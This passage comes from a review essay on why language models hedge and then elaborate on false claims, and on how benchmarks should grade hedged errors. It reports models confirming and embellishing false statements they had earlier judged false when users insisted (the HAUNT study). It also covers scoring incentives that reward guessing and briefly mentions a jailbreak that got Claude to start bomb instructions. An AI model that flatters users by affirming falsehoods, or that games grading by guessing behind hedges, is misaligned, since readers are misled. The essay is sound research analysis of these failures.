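The features had much less influence on what the model wrote about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the features shifted its answers only slightly.

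In Gemma 2B, an older model, one feature tended to be more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. The analysis excluded every question on which the model abstained, so the model had answered these questions despite an internal sign that it might be wrong. The same feature is active on ordinary sentences about things nobody knows yet, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

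*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used circuit tracing, which maps how features strengthen or suppress one another on the way to the model's next word. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model therefore names Michael Jordan's sport but declines to name one for "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

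This suppression can also happen by mistake, when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. For example, when asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. The evidence comes from a small number of examples, and Anthropic estimates that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts.

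A wrongly suppressed "can't answer" response explains a false answer with no caveat well. It explains the Dock Hill answer less well, because that answer included a caveat. The "can't answer" features could lose their influence after the first sentence, but these experiments tested whether a model answers or abstains, not what it writes after a caveat.

### Doubt in the wording and doubt in the answers

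How doubtful a model sounds and how much its answers vary may depend on different internal signals. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for the first of these signals in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using three sets of short trivia questions. A judge model scored each answer's verbal uncertainty, which is 1 minus its decisiveness.

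They then picked out the questions with the most and the least doubtful-sounding answers. For each question they took the model's hidden state at the last token, before it had written any of its answer, and computed:

direction = (average state before doubtful-sounding answers) − (average state before certain-sounding answers)

Adding this direction to the hidden states while the model answered made its wording more doubtful, and subtracting it made the wording more certain. Ji and colleagues call expressed doubt a linear feature because it corresponds to a single direction. The direction they found with questions from TriviaQA also worked on the other two sets, NQ-Open and PopQA. A proposed remedy uses this direction.

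If a model's wording reflected its intrinsic confidence, its verbal uncertainty would rise with semantic entropy, which measures how much its repeated answers differ in meaning. For Llama, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and only 0.05 on PopQA. For Mistral, it was 0.46, 0.24 and 0.15.

Abstentions account for some of this mismatch. A model that writes "I don't know" every time sounds very doubtful, but its semantic entropy is low because all its replies mean the same thing. Llama abstained on 43% of PopQA questions and 5% of TriviaQA questions, so the correlation of 0.05 probably understates how well its wording matched its uncertainty.

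Abstentions don't explain the answers that sounded certain but changed when the model was asked again. Many of these were wrong. Ji and colleagues also predicted Llama's wrong answers on PopQA better by combining verbal uncertainty with semantic entropy than by using semantic entropy alone (AUROC 0.76 versus 0.71), though the difference on TriviaQA was negligible.

This is fairly strong evidence about false confidence in small models, because it shows that a model's tone can change independently of how much its answers vary. It is much weaker evidence about elaboration, since each answer was short and received a single score. The signal for doubtful wording might fade after an opening caveat, which would make the following sentences sound certain. Researchers would have to measure the signal sentence by sentence in long answers to find out.

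### Building on earlier sentences

Each sentence a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so one false claim can lead to others. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested the ChatGPT model of the time and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. Each question asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities.

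ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes" or "no" first and then justified the answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 10,733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577, but that product is 10,731. When asked in a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 10,733 is not divisible by 3. In such separate conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

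Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had made many of these claims to stay consistent with their first word, not because they lacked the knowledge. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because every justification in the test was false, so a model that tended to reject claims in general would also have scored well. The researchers found more convincing evidence when they told the models to think step by step before answering. The errors about senators disappeared, and at most 10% of the answers about primes were wrong.

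*Snowballing* implies that the first error causes the later ones. To test this, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 wrong answers from three chat models, replaced the first false fact in each with the correct one, and had the model write the rest again. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

But replacing the false fact with a different false fact worked about as well. When the researchers asked for the fact by itself, the models got only 2 of the 111 right. So in most cases the models lacked the fact, and couldn't have recognised the mistake even if they hadn't already committed to it. The Dock Hill answer is more like these cases than like the prime numbers, since no model has learned the date of a strike that never happened. It isn't obvious why a false replacement should help, but perhaps writing the rest of the answer again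 is enough to remove some errors.

Sadi and colleagues also tested how often models repeat a false statement in their input. They placed false versions of 111 facts, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements, then asked about them. Pythia 2.8B, a small model that uses attention, repeated the false version in 650 of 666 tests, often for facts it got right without the text. Mamba 2.8B, which had the same training data but carries information forward by a different mechanism, repeated it in 566. The gap was much wider for the 1.4B versions.

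This suggests that the spread of an error depends partly on how a model processes earlier text. However, the prompts included examples with instructions to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated the falsehood was also doing what the prompt required.

For longer answers, the evidence is mostly observational. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that models are more accurate early in an answer than later, and that later claims are more likely to be wrong if earlier ones were. Snowballing would produce this pattern, but a model that makes early mistakes may simply know less about the subject. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) attributes the decline in accuracy to models conditioning on their own output, and argues that errors snowball faster in bigger models.

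*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) studied agents that search for information over many steps and then write a report. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that later errors depended on came from the early stage. The researchers identified these dependencies partly by checking automatically whether one claim followed from another. This method shows which errors are logically connected, but not what the agent would have written without the earlier error.

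Snowballing explains the later details of the Dock Hill answer better than the first detail, the date. Once the model has written that the strike began in March 1911, a settlement "eleven weeks later" is a natural continuation. But the opening caveat is also part of the input, and if the model were only continuing consistently from that caveat, it would not have given a date. Something else must make the date more likely, such as the question itself or the usual form of an answer about a historical event.

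The pressure to finish a sentence doesn't explain the date either. In another of Anthropic's examples, someone tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into starting to give instructions for a bomb. Features that promote grammar and consistency kept it going until the end of the sentence, and then it refused. In the Dock Hill answer, the caveat is already a complete sentence, so the model could have stopped there.

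An experiment like that of Sadi and colleagues could test whether the caveat affects the details that follow. Researchers could take answers that hedge and then elaborate, replace the caveat with a plain statement that the event happened, and have the model write the rest again. If the details barely changed, the caveat probably had little influence on them.

### When the user insists

A user can also push a model to elaborate on a false claim by treating the claim as true. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with a three-step method called HAUNT. Each model first wrote two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. It then judged the same statements without seeing its labels, and could answer "I don't know". Finally, a user mentioned the two false statements as favourite scenes.

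A simpler test used only films. After some conversation about a film, the user asked, "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" and then specified an explicit reference. Dutta and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of the films contain one. The table shows the results.

| | Judged its own statements correctly | Agreed with its own false scenes | Confirmed a Hitler reference at first | Confirmed it by the second prompt |
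|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | very few | 8% | 9% |
| Grok 4 | 97% | 11% | 34% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 13% | 46% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 59% | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 92% | 65% | 59% | 77% |

The first column leaves out "I don't know" answers. Gemini and Claude were about equally good at judging their own statements, but Gemini agreed with most of the false scenes and Claude with very few. So the difference seems to lie in how the models respond to a user rather than in whether they can recognise a false statement. In most cases where a model wrongly confirmed a scene, it had also judged that scene to be false.

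Gemini and DeepSeek often elaborated as well. DeepSeek had invented a scene in *The Shawshank Redemption* in which a prisoner named Red tries to escape in a laundry truck. When a user called that scene a favourite, DeepSeek praised the choice and explained why the scene was so moving.

GPT-5 was much more likely to confirm a vague reference to Hitler than one of its own false scenes. It may be easier to reject a specific scene than to rule out any reference to Hitler in an entire film. According to *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, an announcement from the Rochester Institute of Technology, which led the project, models often mixed accurate details about Hitler into the invented scenes, which made them sound more credible.

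In the same announcement, Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, says that models can "internally recognize that a claim is false" but still affirm and elaborate on it when a user persists. The experiments support this less directly than her wording suggests. The researchers inferred recognition from a correct judgement in a separate prompt and did not measure the model's internal state. And in the Hitler test, the one where users persisted, they had not first asked the model to judge the claim.

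HAUNT explains elaboration better than the studies of internal features do, because the models added details to claims they had rejected elsewhere. But the test didn't require a caveat in the same reply, and someone who asks about Dock Hill may not be insisting on anything. A question such as "When did the strike begin?" could still put some of the same pressure on a model, since it presupposes that there was a strike. PhantomBench's gap between questions about existence and questions about meaning is partly consistent with this.

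### What the scoring rewards

These results all concern finished models, but training may have made those models more likely to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and argue that some are to be expected after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. For example, a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

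Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but most benchmarks give it no reason to. If a model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × penalty for an error

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly, and a correct answer earns 1 point. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, so abstaining is better.

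Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and penalizing wrong answers by t / (1 − t). Answering then has a positive expected score only when the probability of being correct is greater than t. A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (they give 2, which doesn't match their formula).

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examines ten widely used benchmarks. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, and the rubric suggests that an abstention could score lower than a "fair" response that contains false claims.

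Kalai and colleagues' scoring argument explains why a model would guess, but not why it would hedge first. Explaining the hedge requires an inference beyond their argument, about how the grader treats hedged answers. The table gives the expected scores for a guess X with a 20% chance of being right.

| Reply | No penalty, hedges ignored | Penalty of 3, hedges ignored | Penalty of 3, but not for hedged errors |
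|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | 0.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| "I'm not sure, but X" | 0.2 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the grader ignores hedges, "I'm not sure, but X" scores the same as "X", so the model's score doesn't depend on where it hedges. The raters in *Wrong with Confidence* graded hedged answers this way. Penalising errors would discourage guessing, but it wouldn't make the hedges more informative.

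The third column describes a grader that accepts a correct answer after a hedge and doesn't penalise a wrong answer after one. Under this rule, hedging and then guessing is the best reply. The model could put "I'm not sure" before every answer without losing points, which would make the phrase useless to readers. This reasoning doesn't hold if a grader treats every hedged answer as an abstention, because "I'm not sure, but X" would then score 0 even when X is correct.

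A single-answer test doesn't reward extra details, so this arithmetic doesn't explain the settlement and the 400 men. But graders of long answers may reward such details. UNCLE, for example, counts leaving out an expected fact as an error, so a model loses nothing by guessing at it. Training with similar scoring would encourage a model to include as many details as possible.

It is uncertain how much any of this contributes to real answers that hedge and then elaborate. Kalai and colleagues support their case with mathematics and a survey of benchmarks, but neither shows how strongly benchmark scores shape the training of a particular model. Developers also train models to show restraint. For example, Ferrando and colleagues note that Gemma 2's training included examples that encourage abstention. A model could therefore learn to write a caveat from one set of examples and to give a full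 answer from another, without learning that the caveat should limit the answer.

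## Whether a hedged falsehood counts as a hallucination

A model's hallucination rate depends on how the grader treats hedged false answers. If the grader exempts them, a model can lower its rate just by hedging more, but if the grader ignores hedges, a model gets no credit for warning the reader. Researchers disagree about which approach is right, and several recent benchmarks include rules for grading hedged answers.

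### Hallucination as confident error

Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error, meaning false information that a model gives without appropriate qualification. If the model qualifies the error appropriately, they call it "a hypothesis offered for consideration". They compare such a model to a doctor. Patients don't expect her to know everything, but they can trust her as long as she separates firm diagnoses from possibilities she is still testing. To be appropriate, a hedge has to reflect the model's confidence in that particular answer, so adding a hedge to every answer would not be enough.

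Their main argument for this definition is that if every error is a hallucination, a model can avoid hallucinating only by abstaining whenever it might be wrong, which would mean withholding many correct answers. It would withhold few if it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But in the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, confidence separated right from wrong answers to factual questions with an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.85.

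In their simulation, where the AUROC was 0.71, abstaining below a confidence cut-off reduced wrong answers from 25% of questions to 5%, but also removed 52% of the correct answers. The table converts these percentages into counts per 100 questions. In the last column, the model hedges below the same cut-off instead of abstaining.

| Per 100 questions | Answer everything | Abstain when doubtful | Hedge when doubtful |
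|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 75 | 36 | 36 |
| Correct, hedged | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| Wrong, plain | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong, hedged | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| No answer | 0 | 59 | 0 |

By abstaining, the model avoids 20 wrong answers but loses 39 correct ones, about two for every error avoided. Even then, 5 of its remaining 41 answers are wrong (12%), because the 5% target is a share of all questions. Better discrimination would reduce the loss, but at an AUROC of 0.85 the model would still lose about 28% of its correct answers. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher, well above any value Yona and colleagues found reported for questions of this kind.

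In the last column, the model keeps all of its correct answers. Its hallucination rate under the confident-error definition falls from 25% to 5%, though it gives the same 25 wrong answers. The hedges are informative, since 34% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with 12% of the plain ones. But these figures assume that the model's wording follows its confidence exactly. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, most errors had no hedge. Yona and colleagues agree that current models are far from hedging this well.

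They are more optimistic about fixing the wording than about eliminating the errors. Faithful hedging only requires a model to detect and report its own confidence, whereas avoiding all errors requires it to distinguish its true answers from its false ones. They cite research in which models learned to report deliberate safety violations but not hallucinations, and take this as a sign that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally.

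One objection is that models may contain a better signal of truth than researchers have extracted so far. If someone found one with an AUROC of 0.95, models could abstain from most of their errors while withholding few correct answers, and there would be less reason to accept hedged errors. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for every obscure fact, because existing truthfulness probes generalise poorly to new kinds of question.

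They also say developers are often unwilling to give up so many correct answers. That may be changing, since Gemini 4 Carbon seems to decline or only partly answer many of the questions on AA-Omniscience v1.1, though we can't tell from its scores how many of those questions it would have got right.

The definition is less clear when a model is consistently wrong. Suppose a model wrongly gives 1911 every time someone asks when the Dock Hill strike began. If it states the date flatly, its wording matches its confidence, but Yona and colleagues would still call the date a hallucination, "albeit a faithful one". If it writes "perhaps 1911", the hedge understates its confidence but gives the reader a useful warning. Yona and colleagues don't say whether this hedge is appropriate. It is if "appropriate" means suited to the facts, but not if it means reflecting the model's confidence.

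### How many researchers use this definition

Kim and colleagues also define hallucination as confident error. They argue that a confident error is more dangerous than an admission of doubt because it gives the reader no reason to check. They classify both refusals and low-confidence answers, such as "I am not sure but maybe ...", as "expressed uncertainty" rather than hallucination.

In a review of 91 papers about text models with "hallucination" in the title, published from 2021 to 2025 at five major conferences, only 32 (35%) defined hallucination as confident error. Another 36 counted any factual error, however the model worded it, 19 counted output that was unfaithful to a source, and 4 counted output that contradicted itself. Even the 35% may be too high, because it includes papers that define hallucinations as plausible errors, and a plausible error can be hedged, as "It may have begun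 in 1911" is.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work. However, "uncertainty" here covered both the uncertainty stated in a model's answers and the uncertainty researchers estimate from them, for example by measuring how much repeated answers differ. An author could want to keep the researchers' estimates separate from hallucination and still count "perhaps 1911" as a hallucination when the date is false.

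### One hedge can exempt a question

Kim and colleagues' labelling rule doesn't always match their definition. They start with a question that the model fails to answer correctly and ask it again in many ways, using up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and several decoding settings. They then label the question as follows:

- If any version gets a correct answer, the failure is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.
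- If no version gets a correct answer but at least one gets an expression of uncertainty, the label is "expressed uncertainty".
- If every version gets a committed wrong answer, the failure is a "confabulation".

Semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations, and expressed uncertainty does not.

Suppose a user asks when the Dock Hill strike began and the model flatly answers "March 1911". If it replies "I don't know" to just one other version of the question and never answers correctly, then under the rule, the question counts as expressed uncertainty rather than a hallucination, even though the user has read a confident error.

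The more versions of a prompt researchers try, the more likely the model is to admit doubt at least once. Suppose it has a 5% chance of doing so on each of 40 prompts (ten paraphrases, each tried with four instructions). If the prompts were independent, which they wouldn't quite be, the chance of at least one admission would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

Kim and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be. They labelled wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B twice, first using three instructions that asked only for an answer, then adding a fourth that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

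| Share of questions the models failed | Three instructions | With "I don't know" added |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The share that counted as hallucinations fell from 98% to 68%, although the models' answers to the original questions had not changed.

The rule can also count an honest answer as a hallucination. If a model replies "I don't know" to the original question but answers one paraphrase correctly, the label is "semantic illusion", even though the user never saw a false claim.

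These labels are better suited to diagnosing what a model can do than to judging a particular answer, and Kim and colleagues call them diagnostics. They help predict, for example, whether a correction method will work. Methods based on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only about 4% of the confabulations. To measure how often users read confident falsehoods, someone would have to grade the original answers.

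The experiments also provide little evidence about hedged answers. In their appendix, Kim and colleagues count a response as uncertain only if it is an explicit refusal or comes with a confidence score of zero. "I am not sure but maybe 1911" is expressed uncertainty under their opening definition, but the appendix would count it as a committed wrong answer if the model gave it a confidence of, say, 20%. The added instruction also invited the models to abstain, not to hedge and answer. So the results mostly separate abstentions from errors, which is a less controversial distinction.

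### Judging the claim beneath the hedge

Other researchers hold a model responsible for the content of a claim even if it hedges. Jung and Gonen state the strictest version of this view, under which any information about a non-existent thing is a hallucination "by definition". This simplifies grading because nobody has to check each date or place. But PhantomBench's score is more lenient than this principle, because its judge can count an expression of uncertainty as an abstention.

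Soi and colleagues apply different rules to different kinds of claim. In the part of MISHAP-Bench that tests outside knowledge, their instructions to the judge treat hedges as follows:

| What the model writes about | Does a hedge excuse it? |
|---|---|
| Who recorded a clip, where, or with what equipment | Yes, if the model labels its answer as a guess |
| An obscure fact, such as a name, date or technique | No, if the answer is wrong |
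| A measurement of this particular recording, such as its peak frequency | No, even if the model calls the number approximate |
| The contents of a source that does not exist | No, even after a disclaimer |

The judge has to read the whole reply and decide what the model ends up claiming. If the model gives a figure and then withdraws it, the figure doesn't count against the model, but under the instructions "a hedge is not a withdrawal". So "the strike probably began in 1911" would fail, while "some might say 1911, but I have no basis for that date" would probably pass.

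Soi and colleagues are lenient about guesses at who made a recording because nobody could do better than guess. They therefore judge a guess about which microphone someone used more leniently than a hedged guess about an obscure but documented fact. This is slightly odd from the reader's point of view, because the guess about the documented fact has some chance of being right and the reader may be able to look it up, while the guess about the microphone is much harder to check.

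Their rule about non-existent sources is easier to defend. Suppose a user cites an invented book and the model replies, "I can't verify this book, but it probably covers rhythm." The word "probably" applies only to what the book covers, and the reply still implies that the book exists. Similarly, "The cause may have been a pay cut" expresses doubt about the cause of the strike but not about whether the strike happened. A model can therefore hedge every detail of an event and still imply that the event took place.

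Another argument for these stricter rules is that "hypothesis" seems too generous a word for a detail with no basis. Yona and colleagues' example is a group of answers in which the model has 60% confidence. If the model is well calibrated, 60% of those answers are correct, and abstaining would lose them. But assuming the Dock Hill strike never happened, no details about it are correct, so abstaining would lose nothing of value.

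But a model can't always distinguish an invented event from an obscure real one. In PhantomBench, models that abstained more on invented things also tended to abstain more on rare real ones. Training models to say nothing about anything that might not exist would probably make them withhold some correct answers too. The disagreement therefore comes partly from the choice of test questions. Yona and colleagues are mainly concerned with obscure facts that have a correct answer, while the questions in PhantomBench and much of MISHAP-Bench are about things that don't exist.

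#### What a hedged sentence claims

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, set out a factual-correctness rule that doesn't mention hedges. Under this rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains even one claim that contradicts the reference answer, or one specific factual claim that is untrue, even if the main answer is correct.

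This rule doesn't specify how a grader should interpret a hedged sentence. Suppose a model writes "The strike may have begun in 1911" about a strike that began in another year. The sentence is false if the grader reads it as a claim about when the strike began, but then the model gets no credit for expressing doubt. If the grader reads it as claiming only that 1911 is possible, it is almost impossible to refute, and a model could avoid being marked wrong for any falsehood by adding "may".

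Graders can disagree widely when such choices are left open. Valjakka and colleagues collected human labels for 900 answers from three open models released in 2024 (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) and compared them with labels from seven language models acting as judges. The human annotators used the factual-correctness rule. Under one prompt, the judges also had to penalise anything the short reference answer didn't support, including true details. For most combinations of judge and model, agreement with the human labels improved when the prompt asked about factual correctness instead.

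This experiment was about extra details, not hedges, but an unclear rule about hedges could easily cause similar disagreement. If a benchmark's only instruction is to "mark hallucinations", the judge has to decide whether a false claim hedged with "possibly" counts as one.

#### Marking parts of an answer

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, take a more lenient approach to hedges in SHEEP, a benchmark of 20,000 answers to questions about images. They tell annotators to mark factual claims that nobody could verify from the image as hallucinations, but not to mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", because they consider these desirable. The exemption presumably covers the claim that follows the hedge, though an annotator could read it as covering only the hedging words.

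Their annotators mark the exact stretch of text that contains a hallucination, which suits answers that mix hedged and unhedged claims. An annotator can leave "it looks like a farm" unmarked and still mark "built in 1911" in the same sentence.

Deciding where a hallucination begins and ends is hard. In one example, a model was asked what a black sheep was doing. It replied that the sheep was grazing, and described its lowered head and the green lawn around it. All three annotators marked the reply as containing invented content, but one marked the whole reply, another marked two stretches, and the third marked four shorter ones. They would probably disagree even more if they also had to decide how much of the reply an opening caveat covered.

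### The Dock Hill answer under each rule

In the Dock Hill answer, the strike itself and its cause are hedged, while the date and the settlement are not. It is useful to compare it with a version that hedges every detail, such as this invented one:

> I cannot confirm that the Dock Hill miners' strike took place. If it did, it may have begun in 1911, possibly over a pay cut.

The table shows how each rule would probably treat the two answers if the strike never happened. Only Jung and Gonen's rules were designed for invented events like this one, so the other rules apply by analogy.

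| Rule | Original answer | Every detail hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues, if the caveat covers only its own sentence | Date and settlement are hallucinations, cause is a hypothesis | Hypotheses, if the model's confidence is low |
| Yona and colleagues, if the caveat covers everything | Probably no hallucinations | Hypotheses, if the model's confidence is low |
| Kim and colleagues, opening definition | Exempt, unless another prompt gets a correct answer | The same |
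| Kim and colleagues, definition in the appendix | Depends on the other prompts | The same |
| Jung and Gonen, stated principle | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Jung and Gonen, benchmark score | Could go either way | Probably an abstention |
| Soi and colleagues | Hallucination | Probably a hallucination |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Hallucination | Depends on what "may have begun" claims |
| Mickus and colleagues | Date and settlement marked | Probably nothing marked |

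A grader who exempts hedged errors and one who doesn't can often agree on the original answer. The date is false and has no hedge of its own, so it fails under either approach, as long as the grader judges each claim separately and doesn't apply the opening caveat to all of them. The two graders disagree about the second answer, where the model hedged everything but still gave a false year and a false cause.

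Under the confident-error definition, an answer that hedges and then elaborates can therefore still count as a hallucination. Yona and colleagues developed their argument for short factual questions and set long answers aside, but their faithfulness formula scores each assertion separately. In a long answer, then, "I cannot confirm that the strike took place" hedges only the claim that the strike happened, and the date and the settlement can still count as confident errors if they are false.

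But the formula doesn't guarantee this result, because a claim's decisiveness depends on the wording of the whole response. A reader who keeps the opening caveat in mind might give the date a low probability even though the sentence containing it has no hedge. The date would then be a less confident error, or perhaps not a confident error at all. Yona and colleagues don't say how low the probability has to be for an error to no longer count as confident.

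Yona and colleagues seem to prefer more specific hedges. In reply to another possible objection, that users dislike constant hedging, they say a model could flag only the doubtful parts of a long response, such as one date or one line of code. If a model normally did this, readers could reasonably take an unflagged date as a confident one. An opening caveat followed by unhedged details would then be misleading, even if the caveat was accurate.

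Whichever definition a benchmark uses, a single hallucination rate doesn't report plain and hedged errors separately. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting expressed uncertainty separately from hallucinations. Among hedged answers, it would also help to separate abstentions from replies that express doubt and then make a false claim. In the simulation, the model that hedged when doubtful gave 5 plain errors, 20 hedged errors and no abstentions per 100 questions. From those counts, readers can calculate a hallucination rate of 5% if they include only plain errors, or 25% if they include every false claim.

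## What readers take from hedged detail

A hedged error does less harm than an unhedged one only if readers respond to the hedge. Yona and colleagues' case for treating such an error as a hypothesis depends on this. When an answer hedges and then elaborates, readers also have to remember the hedge while reading details that sound certain. Several experiments show that hedges lower readers' confidence, and at least one shows that longer answers raise it. There is much less evidence about how long, hedged answers affect confidence.

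### An opening hedge on a detailed answer

The experiment closest to the Dock Hill answer is in *I'm Not Sure, But…* by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024). In September 2023, they asked 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. These were lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants could also use any other source.

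In two of these groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge. The researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" or an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". They did not change the rest of the answer, so hedged and unhedged answers had the same details and links. The hedged answers closely resemble those in which a model hedges and then elaborates, although the details did not necessarily depend on the doubtful claim.

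| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Used their own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |

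The percentages are estimates from statistical models, so the rows don't average out exactly. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance.

When the AI was wrong, its unhedged answers cut participants' accuracy to 33.0%, from 64.7% without the AI. First-person hedges made up for about half of this loss. Only half of the answers in that group had a hedge. When a wrong answer did have one, accuracy was 52.0%, so participants still gave the AI's wrong answer 48% of the time, even though it had opened by expressing doubt. Some would have been wrong anyway, since people without the AI got 35% of these questions wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues had not planned this breakdown, and it rests on only four questions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

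The hedges also did little to make people check the answers. Participants searched the web for only 34.1% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23.0% of the plain answers in the same group, while nearly everyone without the AI searched. Many said they had relied on the sources linked in the answer, but the software recorded a click on only about a third of answers. One participant said they assumed an answer was right if the title of a link matched it.

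Hedges may also work by making people warier of the system in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants who saw first-person hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for those who never saw a hedge. The group that saw impersonal hedges showed no improvement (32.8%), so the first-person result may be due to chance.

These hedges were equally common on right and wrong answers, so they told readers nothing about which answers to doubt. They raised accuracy partly because the AI was wrong half the time. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same for a better system, random hedges would stop helping once its accuracy reached:

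15.2 / (15.2 + 11.7) = 0.57

For first-person hedges, the break-even point is about 0.7. Both figures are rough because the estimates are noisy, but they show why it matters where a model hedges. If a model is right 90% of the time and hedges at random, its hedges will probably make readers reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

Readers also disagreed about why the system hedged. Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly. A few thought it hedged to avoid liability or to seem thoughtful, and a reader who takes a caveat as legal boilerplate has little reason to check anything. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges), which could discourage developers from including such hedges.

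### Other hedges and uncertainty cues

People seem to take a hedge very seriously when no detail follows it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested how often people relied on trivia answers with different openings. They relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". The rate was also 4% for "I cannot provide a definitive answer, maybe it's", which is close to the Dock Hill caveat. The published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the gap between 4% and 92% is far too large to be noise.

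By contrast, participants in the medical experiment agreed with 73.4% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. The detail after the hedge may have made the difference, but this comparison can't show that. Agreeing with an answer isn't the same as relying on it, and people who never saw the AI's answers agreed with 58.4% of them by chance or through their own research. The hedges also differed, since "it seems like" is weaker than "maybe" as a hedge. To test whether the detail matters, an experiment would have to add it to some of the hedged answers and not to others.

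A newer experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), compared uncertainty cues about single tokens, about relations within an answer and about the answer as a whole. Cues about single tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting errors. Cues about relations and about the whole answer both made people less confident in their own final answers. Cues about relations also led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because people treated the cues themselves as a check on the answer.

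These results complicate Yona and colleagues' suggestion that a model should flag only the doubtful parts of a long answer. Precise flags give a reader more information, but the reader may assume that everything without a flag has been checked. If the flags miss most of the errors, as models' hedges did in the studies of short answers, this assumption will often be wrong.

### Longer answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied both hedging and length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and a UC Irvine announcement (2025) summarises its main result as a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

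In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini had written for their answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities.

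| AUROC | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
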